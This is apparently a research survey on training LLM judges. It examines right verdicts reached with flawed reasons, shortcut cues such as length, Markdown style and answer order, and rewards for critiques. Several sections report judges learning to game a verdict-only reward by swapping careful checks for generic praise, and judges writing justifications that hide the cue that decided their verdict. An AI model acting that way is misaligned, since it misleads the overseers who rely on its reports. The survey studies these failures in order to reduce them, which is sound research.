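Reconsidering does spoil some answers, but a sample made up only of those answers can't be used to estimate how often it helps. On AIME problems, the model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. Over most of that range, further reasoning corrected more answers than it spoiled, though much of the gain probably came from finishing solutions rather than reconsidering them.

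Zhou and colleagues also count changes in both directions, but their figures don't match their description. They say each count covers all the changes from a given length up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as the starting length increases. But the count of correct answers turning wrong grows from 31 to 83.

Whitehouse and colleagues count rechecking among the habits that help the judge J1 make better judgments. They show that J1 became more accurate and that its critiques contain rechecks, but not that the rechecks caused the improvement.

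The reported "verdict flip" rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places. It fell from 37.4% to 27.7% on JudgeBench when the 8B judge was trained on both orders of each pair. But the judge can give different verdicts for the two orders without changing its mind within either critique.

None of the papers on J1, Explanatory Verifier, Self-Trained Verification or DeepSeekMath-V2 reports how often the judge abandoned a correct provisional verdict before and after training. The rise in phrases such as "wait" in RRM's critiques doesn't show how often this happened, because a judge can recheck an answer and keep the same verdict. Researchers could measure it by forcing verdicts partway through the critiques, as Caldarella and colleagues did with solvers, and comparing the checkpoints from before and after training.

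## Can a judge learn the right verdict for the wrong reasons?

Training can also leave a judge scrutinizing answers too little rather than too much. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Answer A sympathizes and offers three bulleted suggestions. Answer B explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practice more. The judge correctly prefers A, but only because a bulleted list is easier to scan. A reward based only on the verdict still reinforces that reason.

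### A lucky guess earns the full reward

Suppose a judge writes 1,000 critiques, each to choose between two answers. Half of the critiques are sound and always lead to the right verdict. In the other half, the critique is unsound and the judge guesses, so it is right half the time. The judge gets 750 verdicts right, or 75%, and a third of those rest on unsound critiques. If it were instead solving problems with 1,000 possible answers each, its 500 guesses would yield an average of 0.5 right answers, and only about 0.1% of its right answers would come from guessing.

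Even in mathematics, developers often drop multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from training or rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank questions. Zongqi Wang and colleagues point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that this won't work for a pairwise judge, because choosing between two answers is the whole task. J1's stricter reward, which requires the right verdict with the answers in both orders, helps a little. A guess then succeeds only a quarter of the time, and the unsound share of rewarded critiques falls from a third to a fifth. But a judge that always picks the answer with bullet points chooses the same answer in either order, so the stricter reward doesn't discourage this.

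Under the same assumptions, a GRPO group of eight contains four sound critiques with the right verdict and four guesses, two of them right. The two correct guesses each get an advantage of +0.58, the same as each sound critique. The two wrong guesses each get −1.73, so the four guesses average −0.58. Rewarding lucky guesses therefore slows learning, but it doesn't train the judge to stop checking.

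A judge can learn to reach the right verdict through a shortcut. Suppose a small judge that checks programs line by line makes mistakes and is right only 75% of the time, while preferring the more detailed answer is right 80% of the time. The reward then favors the preference for detail, even though detail has little to do with whether a program runs. It favors checking only if the judge's checks are right more often than the best shortcut in the training pairs.

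### How often the reasons don't match

Zongqi Wang and colleagues measured how often right verdicts come with flawed critiques. On pairs from HelpSteer3, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the decisive arguments in the human critique and in the judge's critique, then counted the matches. Two arguments matched only if they made the same point about the same answer. Gemini computed an F1 score from these counts, and critiques scoring 0.5 or lower were classed as flawed.

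By this standard, the critique was flawed in 44.24% of the right verdicts from a 7B RM-R1 judge, 33.62% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. In a similar test on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, right answers hardly ever came with invalid solutions. Claude and Gemini are general models prompted to judge, so a judge can have this problem without any training on judging. The figures don't show how much such training adds to the problem.

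The measure can be harsh on judges that give more arguments than the human did. If the human identifies a fatal error, then under the grading prompt that error counts as the human's only argument. A judge that identifies the same error and adds two other decisive arguments has a recall of 1 and a precision of one third. Its F1 is exactly 0.5, so its critique counts as flawed.

If the judges were guessing whenever they wrote a flawed critique, about half of those verdicts would be right. Nearly all the wrong verdicts came with flawed critiques, so you can estimate the actual share from the judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3. The estimates are 45% for RM-R1, 54% for Gemini and 58% for Claude. Guessing could explain these figures, but so could a mixture of unusual but valid reasons and confident mistakes.

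Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check whether each judge's critique identified the key reasons in a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave the right verdict on 88.5% of pairs, but in 36.7% of those cases its reasons didn't match the reference. Even if its reasons were also mismatched for every wrong verdict, 74% of the verdicts with mismatched reasons would still be right, compared with 50% from guessing. The judge must therefore have relied on something better than chance, which could have been a surface cue, a valid reason missing from the reference, or a check that it never wrote down.

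### The same model before and after training

Binghai Wang and colleagues provide the most direct test of what training does to a judge's reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, they define a measure called rationale consistency. First, GPT-5 turns the annotators' comments on each pair of answers into a checklist of three to seven specific points. The judge then lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in order of importance, and gives its verdict. Another model scores how fully each reason covers a human point, from 0 to 1, and matches reasons to points so that the total is as high as possible. Each reason can match only one point, which stops a judge from earning credit for several points with one vague remark. Rationale consistency is

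$$RC=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{h_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $S_k$ is the total matching score on pair $k$, and $h_k$ is the number of human points. In the Tips case, o3 gets 0.75 and o3-mini gets 0.

Binghai Wang and colleagues trained judges with GRPO on HelpSteer3, rewarding only the right verdict. Rationale consistency, which measures how well a judge's reasons match those of human annotators, fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108 on 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. That is a drop from about 1.1 matched human points per pair to 0.9. On 207 creative-writing pairs, with checklists from a different group of annotators, it fell from 0.2385 to 0.1677. The measure includes pairs the judge gets wrong, so it should have risen if training had improved verdicts by improving reasons. A judge also rewarded for its reasons earned almost the same verdict reward during training, and its rationale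 consistency rose on both sets. The first judge could therefore have learned these verdicts without giving worse reasons.

Binghai Wang and colleagues call a right verdict reached for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually describes a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Nothing in their experiments suggests that the judges planned to deceive anyone.

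Lai and colleagues ran a similar test on two Qwen3 models, which they trained using PPO with a reward for the right verdict. They call a right verdict with mismatched reasons "spurious correctness", and measured its share of all right verdicts:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
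| Qwen3-14B, before training | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |

The 14B judge's reasons got clearly worse on all three sets, while its accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points. The 8B judge's rates hardly changed. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy rose from 82.7% to 89.2%, so the share of pairs on which it gave the right verdict with matching reasons also rose, from 62.4% to 66.1%. Training on verdicts alone therefore doesn't always make a judge's reasons worse, but two models are too few to show why the results differed.

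Among judges that had finished training, RRM-32B gave mismatched reasons for 59.0% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3. The 32B RM-R1 judge built on a distilled model did so for 50.7%, and the RM-R1 judge built on an ordinary instruction-tuned model for only 32.9%. This last judge was trained to imitate critiques from Claude and o3 before reinforcement learning, which may have taught it to give better reasons.

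More thinking usually went with better reasons. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B had mismatched reasons in 34.9% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 44.8% for the version without long reasoning. But for DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking raised the rate from 24.9% to 29.5%.

### From evidence to praise

Binghai Wang and colleagues also found that the judge gave different kinds of reasons after training. Before training, most of its reasons cited specific evidence, such as the location of an error. After training on verdicts alone, it more often claimed an error without locating it, as in "the code has a logical error", or claimed that one answer was more detailed. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to label the flaws in each reason. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. Reasons about style alone and reasons that nobody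 could confirm or refute from the two answers also became more common.

The researchers conclude that the judge replaced laborious checks with easier cues that earned nearly the same reward. If they are right, training made the judge check less, which is the opposite of excessive doubt.

One of their examples is a request for a video-game character's list of moves. Answer B gets the name of the setting wrong, formats its lists inconsistently, and leaves out a section on the character's unique abilities. Before training, the judge got credit for one of these three points because it mentioned that A had the section. After training, it praised A's formatting and spelling and said A included all the required sections, but it got no credit. Saying that A has every required section comes close to saying that B lacks one, so at least some of the drop here comes from how the judge phrased its reasons.

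In another example, the user wants to stop a Python tool from adding certain imports. The trained judge praises A for using the real command-line option, but that option doesn't exist. The researchers present this as a decline, but the judge had accepted the same option before training. After training, it dropped a correct objection to the option in B and instead praised A's organization and foresight.

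The checklists also make it hard for praise to earn credit. GPT-5 was told to keep only faults, so praise for A matches a human point only if it also identifies a fault in B. The increase in one-sided praise would therefore have lowered rationale consistency even if the judge had noticed as many faults as before.

The reward also affects the judges' vocabulary. Zongqi Wang and colleagues compared a judge trained on verdicts alone with one that was also rewarded for matching human critiques. The first used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, and the second used 4,436. The first favored words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the second used "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often. Wang and colleagues give no count for the model before training, so the gap may come mostly from the second judge learning human phrasing.

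A critique's length may not show whether the judge reached its verdict for the right reasons. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges trained with different rewards and found that their critiques differed in quality but were about the same length. In a separate comparison on Gemma3-12B, the share of right verdicts with mismatched reasons was 25.81% when the judge received no reward for its critiques and 17.14% when it did.

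### Are the reasons really worse?

Annotators don't write down every good reason for preferring an answer, so a judge's reasons can differ from theirs and still be right. The best general models that Binghai Wang and colleagues tested reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4, but that probably doesn't mean most of the models' reasoning was bad.

How large the problem appears also depends heavily on how you measure it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of mismatched reasons on HelpSteer3 was 26.10% in Zongqi Wang and colleagues' test but 12.4% in Lai and colleagues' test. Li and colleagues applied two measures to the same judge, with GPT-5.5 as the grader for both. They found that about 83% of the judge's right verdicts came with an adequate critique, but the F1 agreement between its critiques and the human ones was only 19.36%.

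A single rate of mismatched reasons is therefore hard to interpret. Comparing the same model before and after training is more informative, because any gaps in the reference reasons are the same both times. The judge could have moved from the annotators' reasons to other valid ones, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation because generic praise also increased.

All of these studies also rely on a model to grade the match. Zongqi Wang and colleagues tested their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. It agreed with 45 of the labels, or 92%, but with so few critiques its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. If it makes mistakes equally often in both directions, its own measured mismatch rate of 26.10% corresponds to a true rate of about 21%. When Gemini had to decide whether a critique was correct without a human critique to compare it with,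 it agreed with only 36 of the 49 labels.

Binghai Wang and colleagues found that two different graders gave almost identical scores across models ($R^2=0.983$), so the result doesn't depend on which of the two you use, but both could make the same mistakes. In Lai and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the critiques. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, it wrote the explanations from the correct label, without any human reasons. It also had the lowest mismatch rate of any judge on all three sets, as you might expect when a model grades its own critiques against its own explanations.

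The hardest problem is that a judge's written reasons may not be what led to its verdict. Binghai Wang and colleagues asked for a list of reasons before the verdict, but a reasoning model can do most of its reasoning before it starts the list. Since the reward doesn't depend on the list, a judge could check both answers carefully and then write a cursory one. Its rationale consistency would fall even though its judging was as good as before. The critique would still be less useful to anyone reading it to catch the judge's mistakes.

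There is some evidence that a judge's verdicts can conflict with its stated reasons or be reached without them. When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed metadata labels in tests of judges of summaries and found that the judges often gave after-the-fact justifications. It covers only summarization and reports no confidence intervals. A more direct test for a trained judge would replace one of its listed reasons with a false one and check whether the verdict changes.

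### Judges that can solve the problem but misjudge the answers

A judge may also have the knowledge it needs and fail to use it. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had models solve problems and judge pairs of answers to the same problems. It defines the solve-to-judge gap as how often a model misjudged the answers to a problem it had solved correctly. Across twelve models, the average gap ranged from 14% to 37%.

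In one problem, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y=3f(2x)+1$, and the task is to find a point on $y=f(x)$ and add its coordinates. Substituting gives $f(8)=2$, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B worked this out when it solved the problem, but as a judge it approved an answer that gave the point as (2, 2) and the sum as 4. It then criticized the correct answer, saying that (8, 2) did not follow from the steps.

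Some of the gap comes from lucky guesses in solving. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, offers four options per question, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.0% of the questions correctly. A model that knew 9% of the answers and guessed the rest would get about the same score, and about 70% of its correct answers would be lucky. Unsurprisingly, Qwen2.5-7B misjudged 44.5% of the GPQA questions it had answered correctly. The results on MATH are better evidence because those problems have no options to guess from, and the gap there was still 33.7%.

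Training on verdicts alone narrowed the gap. Qwen2.5-7B's average gap fell from 37.3% to 30.4%. The 7B distilled model behind RM-R1 and RRM had a gap of 30.2%, which training reduced to 23.6% for RM-R1 and 25.6% for RRM. At 32B, the gap fell from 16.0% to 13.9% for RM-R1 and 14.9% for RRM. The verdict reward may therefore have led judges to use more of what they knew on problems with checkable answers. But the gap depends only on verdicts, so a judge that learned a better cue would also narrow it.

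Sun and colleagues narrowed the gap further, to 21.1%, by also rewarding the judge for solving the problem correctly before it compared the answers. Rewarding only the solution widened the gap to 44.5%, so a judge trained to work out the right answer first may still not use it to reach its verdict.

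## Which surface cues do trained judges still follow?

When a judge can't tell which answer is better, training can teach it to choose by a surface cue such as length. The judge in the earlier example gets about 750 of 1,000 training pairs right by working out half of them and guessing on the rest. If the longer answer is better in 60% of the pairs, the judge can raise its score to about 800 by choosing the longer answer whenever it is unsure. But on a test of 1,000 pairs where the longer answer is always worse, the same habit would give it a score of only about 500. The 60% is invented, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in preference datasets.

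Answer order works differently, because developers can put the better answer first exactly half the time. A judge that picks the first answer whenever it is unsure then earns the same reward, on average, as one that guesses. An ordinary verdict reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages this habit.

### Training J1 on both orders

Whitehouse and colleagues compared three ways of training the 8B J1 judge. They showed it each pair in one random order, showed it both orders, or showed it both and rewarded it only if it was right each time. These are the results on PPE Correctness, the half of PPE with checkable answers:

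| 8B judge | Right in one order | Right in the other | Right in both | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, before training | 54.7 | 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| EvalPlanner (DPO) | 53.0 | 52.4 | 37.3 | 25.7 |
| J1, one order | 58.3 | 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| J1, both orders | 59.2 | 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| J1, both orders, stricter reward | 58.4 | 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Adding the second order to the training data made almost no difference. It seemed to help on JudgeBench, where flips fell from 32.9% to 27.7%, but JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, compared with about 12,700 in PPE Correctness.

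The stricter reward reduced flips by 8.1 points and raised position-consistent accuracy by 4.8 points. But accuracy in a single order fell slightly, so the judge became more consistent but no better at finding the right answer. The share of pairs it got wrong in both orders must have risen by roughly 3 to 6 points. The figures don't sum exactly, probably because some verdicts were unreadable. EvalPlanner is a more extreme case. It flipped least of all but was barely better than guessing in either order.

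The stricter reward may have this effect because it favors any rule that picks the same answer both times. When the judge can't decide between two answers, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Choosing the answer whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet would succeed half the time, and choosing the longer one would succeed 60% of the time in the example above. The stricter reward therefore increases length's advantage over guessing from 10 points to 35. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how correcting one bias in reward models can redirect training toward another. Whitehouse and colleagues don't report whether the stricter reward made J1 favor longer answers.

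A larger model helped more than the stricter reward did. On the PPE pairs, the 70B judge, trained on both orders with the ordinary reward, changed its verdict when the order was swapped 21.9% of the time and was right in both orders 61.2% of the time.

### Pointwise judges tie instead

Pointwise judges avoid the order effect by scoring each answer separately, but they can give both answers the same score. Before training, the 8B Llama model tied on 25.1% of the PPE Correctness pairs. J1's pointwise reward treats a tie as a failure, and after training the model tied on 9.4%. The 70B judge tied more often than the trained 8B model, on 13.7% of pairs. On JudgeBench, the rates were 26.9% for the untrained 8B model, 8.0% for the trained one and 16.6% for the 70B judge.

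The pointwise 8B judge got 53.8% of the PPE pairs right, compared with 43.9% for the best pairwise judge of that size when that judge had to be right in both orders. With its ties broken at random, the pointwise judge would score 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise judges in a single order, so its lead doesn't mean it is better at telling answers apart.

Ties are easy to reduce, though, by averaging several scores for each answer. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 sampled scores, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.7% for the 8B model and from 65.0% to 74.8% for the 70B model. Averaging won't correct a preference for long answers, which affects pointwise judges as easily as pairwise ones.

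### Order tests of JudgeLRM and JudgePanel

Chen and colleagues tested JudgeLRM-7B and its starting model by swapping the order of the answers in JudgeLM's validation pairs. The share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders rose from 77.11% for the starting model to 84.50% for JudgeLRM. The share in which the model favored whichever answer came first fell from 12.96% to 5.39%, while the share in which it favored whichever came second barely moved, from 9.93% to 10.11%. The gap between the two biases therefore grew from about 3 points to 4.7 and changed direction, though the researchers call the result more balanced. JudgeLRM was prompted to avoid order, length and style bias, but when its verdict changed with the order, it favored the second answer about two times in three.

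In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used imitation and then reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B to write out a discussion among several imagined evaluators. The judge was consistent on 82.61% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 79.35% for Skywork-Critic, a 70B judge. On RewardBench, its consistency was 92.35%, slightly below that of both Skywork-Critic and the 7B CompassJudger-2. They claim the highest consistency on every benchmark, but this is true only of a version with extra training on each benchmark's type of task.

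The JudgePanel results can't show how training affected order bias, because the order test leaves out the untrained Qwen3-14B. One figure is also doubtful. On RM-Bench, the judge was supposedly right in both orders on 89.54% of items, but its ordinary accuracy was only 87.54%. A judge can't be right in both orders more often than in one, unless the two figures cover different items.

General models that are prompted to judge, but not trained for it, vary widely in position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the order. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found almost none in five such models, while in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges favored the first answer in all five languages. A trained judge's position bias could therefore come from its training or from the model it started as.

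### Longer and fancier answers

Style now seems to be a bigger problem than order, at least for prompted judges. *Judging the Judges* tested five models on the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, and four strongly preferred the Markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average, so readability can't explain most of the judges' preference.

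RM-Bench measures the effect of style on accuracy. Besides the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the fancier style, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes easy ones, where the right answer has it, and normal ones, where the styles match. A judge that ignored style would score about the same on all three. *ReasonGRM* (2025) gives this breakdown for two RM-R1 judges, and Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, give it for several scalar reward models:

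| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Drop from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 32B, from an instruction-tuned model | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 15.9 |
| RM-R1 32B, from a distilled model | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 12.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 78.0 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |

The RM-R1 judges still follow style, but less than the scalar models do. The smaller scalar model did worse than chance on the hard comparisons, so it chose the fancier wrong answer more often than the plainer right one. RM-R1's smaller drop in accuracy may not be due to reinforcement learning, because its starting models could already solve many of the problems, and a judge that can solve a problem has less need of surface cues. Whitehouse and colleagues report only J1's overall score on RM-Bench, which could rise even if J1's preference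 for style stayed the same.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer the clearest comparison of one model before and after training in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They took pairs of answers from HelpSteer3 and added one of twelve misleading cues to each pair. Usually, they had a model rewrite the worse answer to be, for example, longer, more confident or better formatted, and the better answer to be less so. Other cues included swapping the order of the answers or saying that most people preferred the worse one. They then measured how many of the judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

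| Qwen2.5-7B judge | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Warm-up only | 72.8 | 60.8 | 26.4 |
| Warm-up and GRPO, ordinary pairs | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Warm-up and GRPO, some pairs with cues | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |

GRPO on ordinary pairs made the judge somewhat harder to mislead. But the last column overstates the cues' effect, because an unstable judge changes some verdicts whenever the text changes. Before training, 886 of the judge's verdicts changed from right to wrong, but 416 changed from wrong to right. The net loss in accuracy was 10.4 points before training and 8.2 after, so most of the cues' effect remained.

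### Does reasoning help a judge ignore the cues?

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found that Qwen3-4B was less biased by order, length and other cues with its thinking mode on. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that reasoning helps, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini lost only 10% to 12% of their correct verdicts. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, a large model without long reasoning, lost about the same share as o4-mini (12.4% and 12.3%), so general ability could explain much of the difference between these models and the 7B judge. Reasoning also didn't protect o4-mini from length bias, to which it lost 30.5% of its correct verdicts, compared with 13.0% for Kimi.

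The researchers' own training runs provide a better test. They first trained one judge on verdicts alone, then put it through the same GRPO stage as the others, on pairs that included cues. It lost 14.3% of its correct verdicts. Judges that first learned to reason from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.8%, 12.1% and 14.1%. Learning to reason first therefore reduced the loss by 0.2 to 3.5 points, depending on which model supplied the examples. Most of the judges' resistance to the cues came from training on pairs that contained them.

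Text that looks like reasoning can itself become a new cue. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models remain open to bias, though less so on factual content, and links some of their weaknesses to training that favors such text. To test this with one of their twelve cues, Zhou and colleagues separated the two answers with "wait, wait, wait" and a promise to think, as if the second answer corrected the first. This misled the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 11.4% of the pairs it had judged correctly, compared with 33.7% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B.

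A critique can also hide the cue that decided the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to answers and found that judges chose an answer more often if it was labeled as new. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses a similar design and checks whether the judge's justification mentions the label when the verdict changes. A preference for length is harder to detect this way, because the judge can justify it plausibly by calling long answers "comprehensive", a word that judges trained on verdicts alone already favor. To distinguish a preference for length from a preference for thoroughness, you could pad the worse answer with repetition and see whether the judge still praises its detail.

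### What the training pairs teach by accident

The judge trained on pairs with cues became 5.3 points more accurate when Zhou and colleagues added cues to the worse answers. A judge that had learned to ignore the cues would have scored about the same with or without them, so this one probably learned to penalize them. In the added training pairs, GPT-4o had written worse answers that contained subtle errors and prominently displayed a cue, so the cue itself predicted the label. A judge that penalizes cues would mark down a good answer for citing its sources. Zhou and colleagues could test for this by adding the cues to the better answers instead.

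A judge trained on J1's synthetic pairs could learn to rely on a different cue, whether the answer matches the request. Most of the worse answers respond to an altered request, so the judge can often succeed just by spotting the mismatch. If the user asks for a vegetarian lasagne and the worse answer is a recipe with beef, the judge doesn't have to consider whether either recipe would work. This skill is narrow, but it isn't purely a shortcut, because following the request is part of an answer's quality.

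The benchmark scores fit this explanation. Many of RewardBench's hard chat pairs have a similar origin, with a worse answer that responds to a related but different instruction. EvalPlanner, which learned from the same pairs as J1 by a different method, shows the same pattern of gains:

| Judge | RewardBench, hard chat | PPE, human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 46.1 | 56.4 |
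| EvalPlanner 8B | 84.0 | 55.5 |
| J1 8B | 80.3 | 60.3 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 77.4 | 65.9 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 89.5 | 65.6 |
| J1 70B | 90.1 | 66.3 |

The 8B versions of J1 and EvalPlanner both gained more than 34 points on hard chat, but on ordinary human preferences J1 gained 3.9 points and EvalPlanner lost 0.9. The 8B judges had plenty of room to improve on human preferences, whereas the 70B judges had little, since even DeepSeek-R1 scored only 68.0.

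Test pairs also contain surface cues that reveal the better answer. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the better answer often has its final result in a box, while the worse one has it after the heading "Answer". A judge that had learned to prefer boxed results would do well on these pairs without checking the mathematics.

### Methods from scalar reward models

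Two methods may help scalar reward models rely less on such cues. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduces one of them, PRISM, which measures features such as length and flattery and penalizes the reward model when its scores correlate with them. Across RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, but its accuracy fell from 90.6% on the easy comparisons to 46.9% on the hard ones. Formatting may explain some of the drop. The correlation across prompts can also be near zero even if the model prefers the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

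You could apply the same penalty to a pointwise judge's scores, but subtracting it from the reward for a whole batch would not work, because under GRPO a penalty that is the same for every critique of a pair would cancel out.

DynaCF takes a more direct approach. Liu and colleagues use simple rules to strip formatting, wordiness and stock phrases from the better answer, then see how much the model's preference changes. They give a pair less weight in training if the change is large:

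$$w=\max(0.1,\ 1-s)$$

Here $s$ is the average change in the gap between the two answers' scores, plus a penalty if the preference reverses. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the weighting raised a 4B model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% and an 8B model's from 49.8% to 54.4%, with almost no change on the easy ones. Calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered the 4B model's accuracy on the hard comparisons to 38.5%, because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts that the weights were meant to detect.

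Neither group tried its method on a judge that writes critiques. DynaCF's check would be the easiest to adapt, since you can show such a judge the original pair and the stripped one and compare its verdicts. You could also extend J1's stricter reward so that the judge has to be right on both versions. A judge that favored formatting would then lose reward, just as one that favors the first answer already does. These checks would take far more compute than in a scalar model, because the judge has to write another critique for each one.

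## Does rewarding the critique itself solve the problem?

Developers can only remove the shortcuts they have thought of. A more general remedy is to reward the judge for its reasons as well as its verdict. In most experiments so far, this brings the judge's reasons closer to those humans give and improves its verdicts by a few points. But it also gives the judge something new to exploit, and the clearest cases of inflated critique length come from rewarding critiques rather than verdicts.

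### A bonus for matching human reasons

Zongqi Wang and colleagues call their method RM-NLHF, short for reward modeling from natural language human feedback. It relies on pairs for which people wrote down their reasons, as in HelpSteer3. A grader, GPT-5 mini, scores each critique against the human one with the same F1 measure that Wang and colleagues used to identify flawed critiques. If $T$ decisive arguments match, the human gave $N_h$ and the judge gave $N_j$, then

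$$F_1=\frac{2T}{N_h+N_j}$$

The judge's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is invalid}\\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1\le 0.5\\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1>0.5\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

In the Tips advertisements example, suppose the human's decisive arguments are that A never names the product and that A breaks the limit. A judge prefers B for both reasons and adds that B sounds more upbeat. Two arguments match, so $F_1=4/(2+3)=0.8$, and with $\lambda=0.5$ the judge earns 1.5. If it prefers B only because of the emoji, it earns 1. If it gives both of the human's arguments but still chooses A, it earns 0.

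Few preference datasets include human reasons. In the main RM-NLHF training set, 36,255 of about 164,000 pairs have them. For the rest, a second model called MetaRM predicts the reward from the request, the two answers and the critique. MetaRM learns from the pairs with human reasons. At each training step, it first updates on the judge's latest critiques of those pairs and then scores the critiques of the others. If the verdict is right, the judge earns

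$$1+\max(0,\ \hat R-1)$$

where $\hat R$ is MetaRM's prediction.

With this formula, the bonus depends partly on the probability MetaRM assigns to the verdict being right. Suppose that probability is 80%, and MetaRM gives the critique a 50% chance of earning a bonus of 0.5 if the verdict is right. Its best prediction is then $0.8\times1.25=1.0$, so the judge gets no bonus. But the label has already shown that the verdict is right, so the expected bonus should be 0.25.

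Updating the MetaRM helped slightly. In smaller runs where half the HelpSteer3 pairs kept their human reasons, a 7B judge averaged 55.5% with an updated MetaRM and 54.9% with a frozen one. It averaged 53.5% when it could earn a bonus only on the pairs with human reasons. Wang and colleagues found this worse than rewarding verdicts alone on all the pairs, and attribute the result to conflict between the two kinds of reward.

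### Multiplying the verdict by the reasons

Binghai Wang and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen team, use a stricter design. They match the judge's ranked list of reasons with the human checklist, as they do to measure rationale consistency, but score the match by average precision:

$$AP=\frac{1}{h}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

Here $h$ is the number of human points, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. The reward is $AP$ if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

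The checklist for the Tips case has four points. If a judge gives five reasons and the first, second and fourth match the checklist, its score is $(1+1+\tfrac{3}{4})/4=0.69$. If the same three reasons come third, fourth and fifth, the score is $(\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{2}{4}+\tfrac{3}{5})/4=0.36$. This scoring therefore rewards the judge for putting the points that people care about before its other reasons.

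The two designs treat a right verdict with unmatched reasons very differently. Suppose a GRPO group of eight critiques contains four with the right verdict and matching reasons, two with the right verdict and no matching reasons, and two with the wrong verdict. Let $\lambda$ be 0.5, and let the four matching lists have the same average precision. The advantages are:

| Critiques | Verdict reward only | RM-NLHF | Qwen team's method |
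|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, matching reasons (4) | +0.58 | +0.82 | +1.00 |
| Right verdict, no matching reasons (2) | +0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Wrong verdict (2) | −1.73 | −1.63 | −1.00 |

The Qwen team's method discourages a correct verdict reached by luck as strongly as a wrong verdict. It also discourages a sound critique just as strongly if the annotators didn't write down its reasons.

### How much do the judges improve?

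Removing only the critique bonus from RM-NLHF lowered the 7B judge's reported average over seven benchmarks from 0.6481 to 0.6158. But 0.6481 appears to be a mistake, because the seven scores listed for the full method average 0.6344. The averages for the other versions are correct. If the individual scores are right, the bonus added 1.9 points to the average instead of 3.2. It still improved results on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

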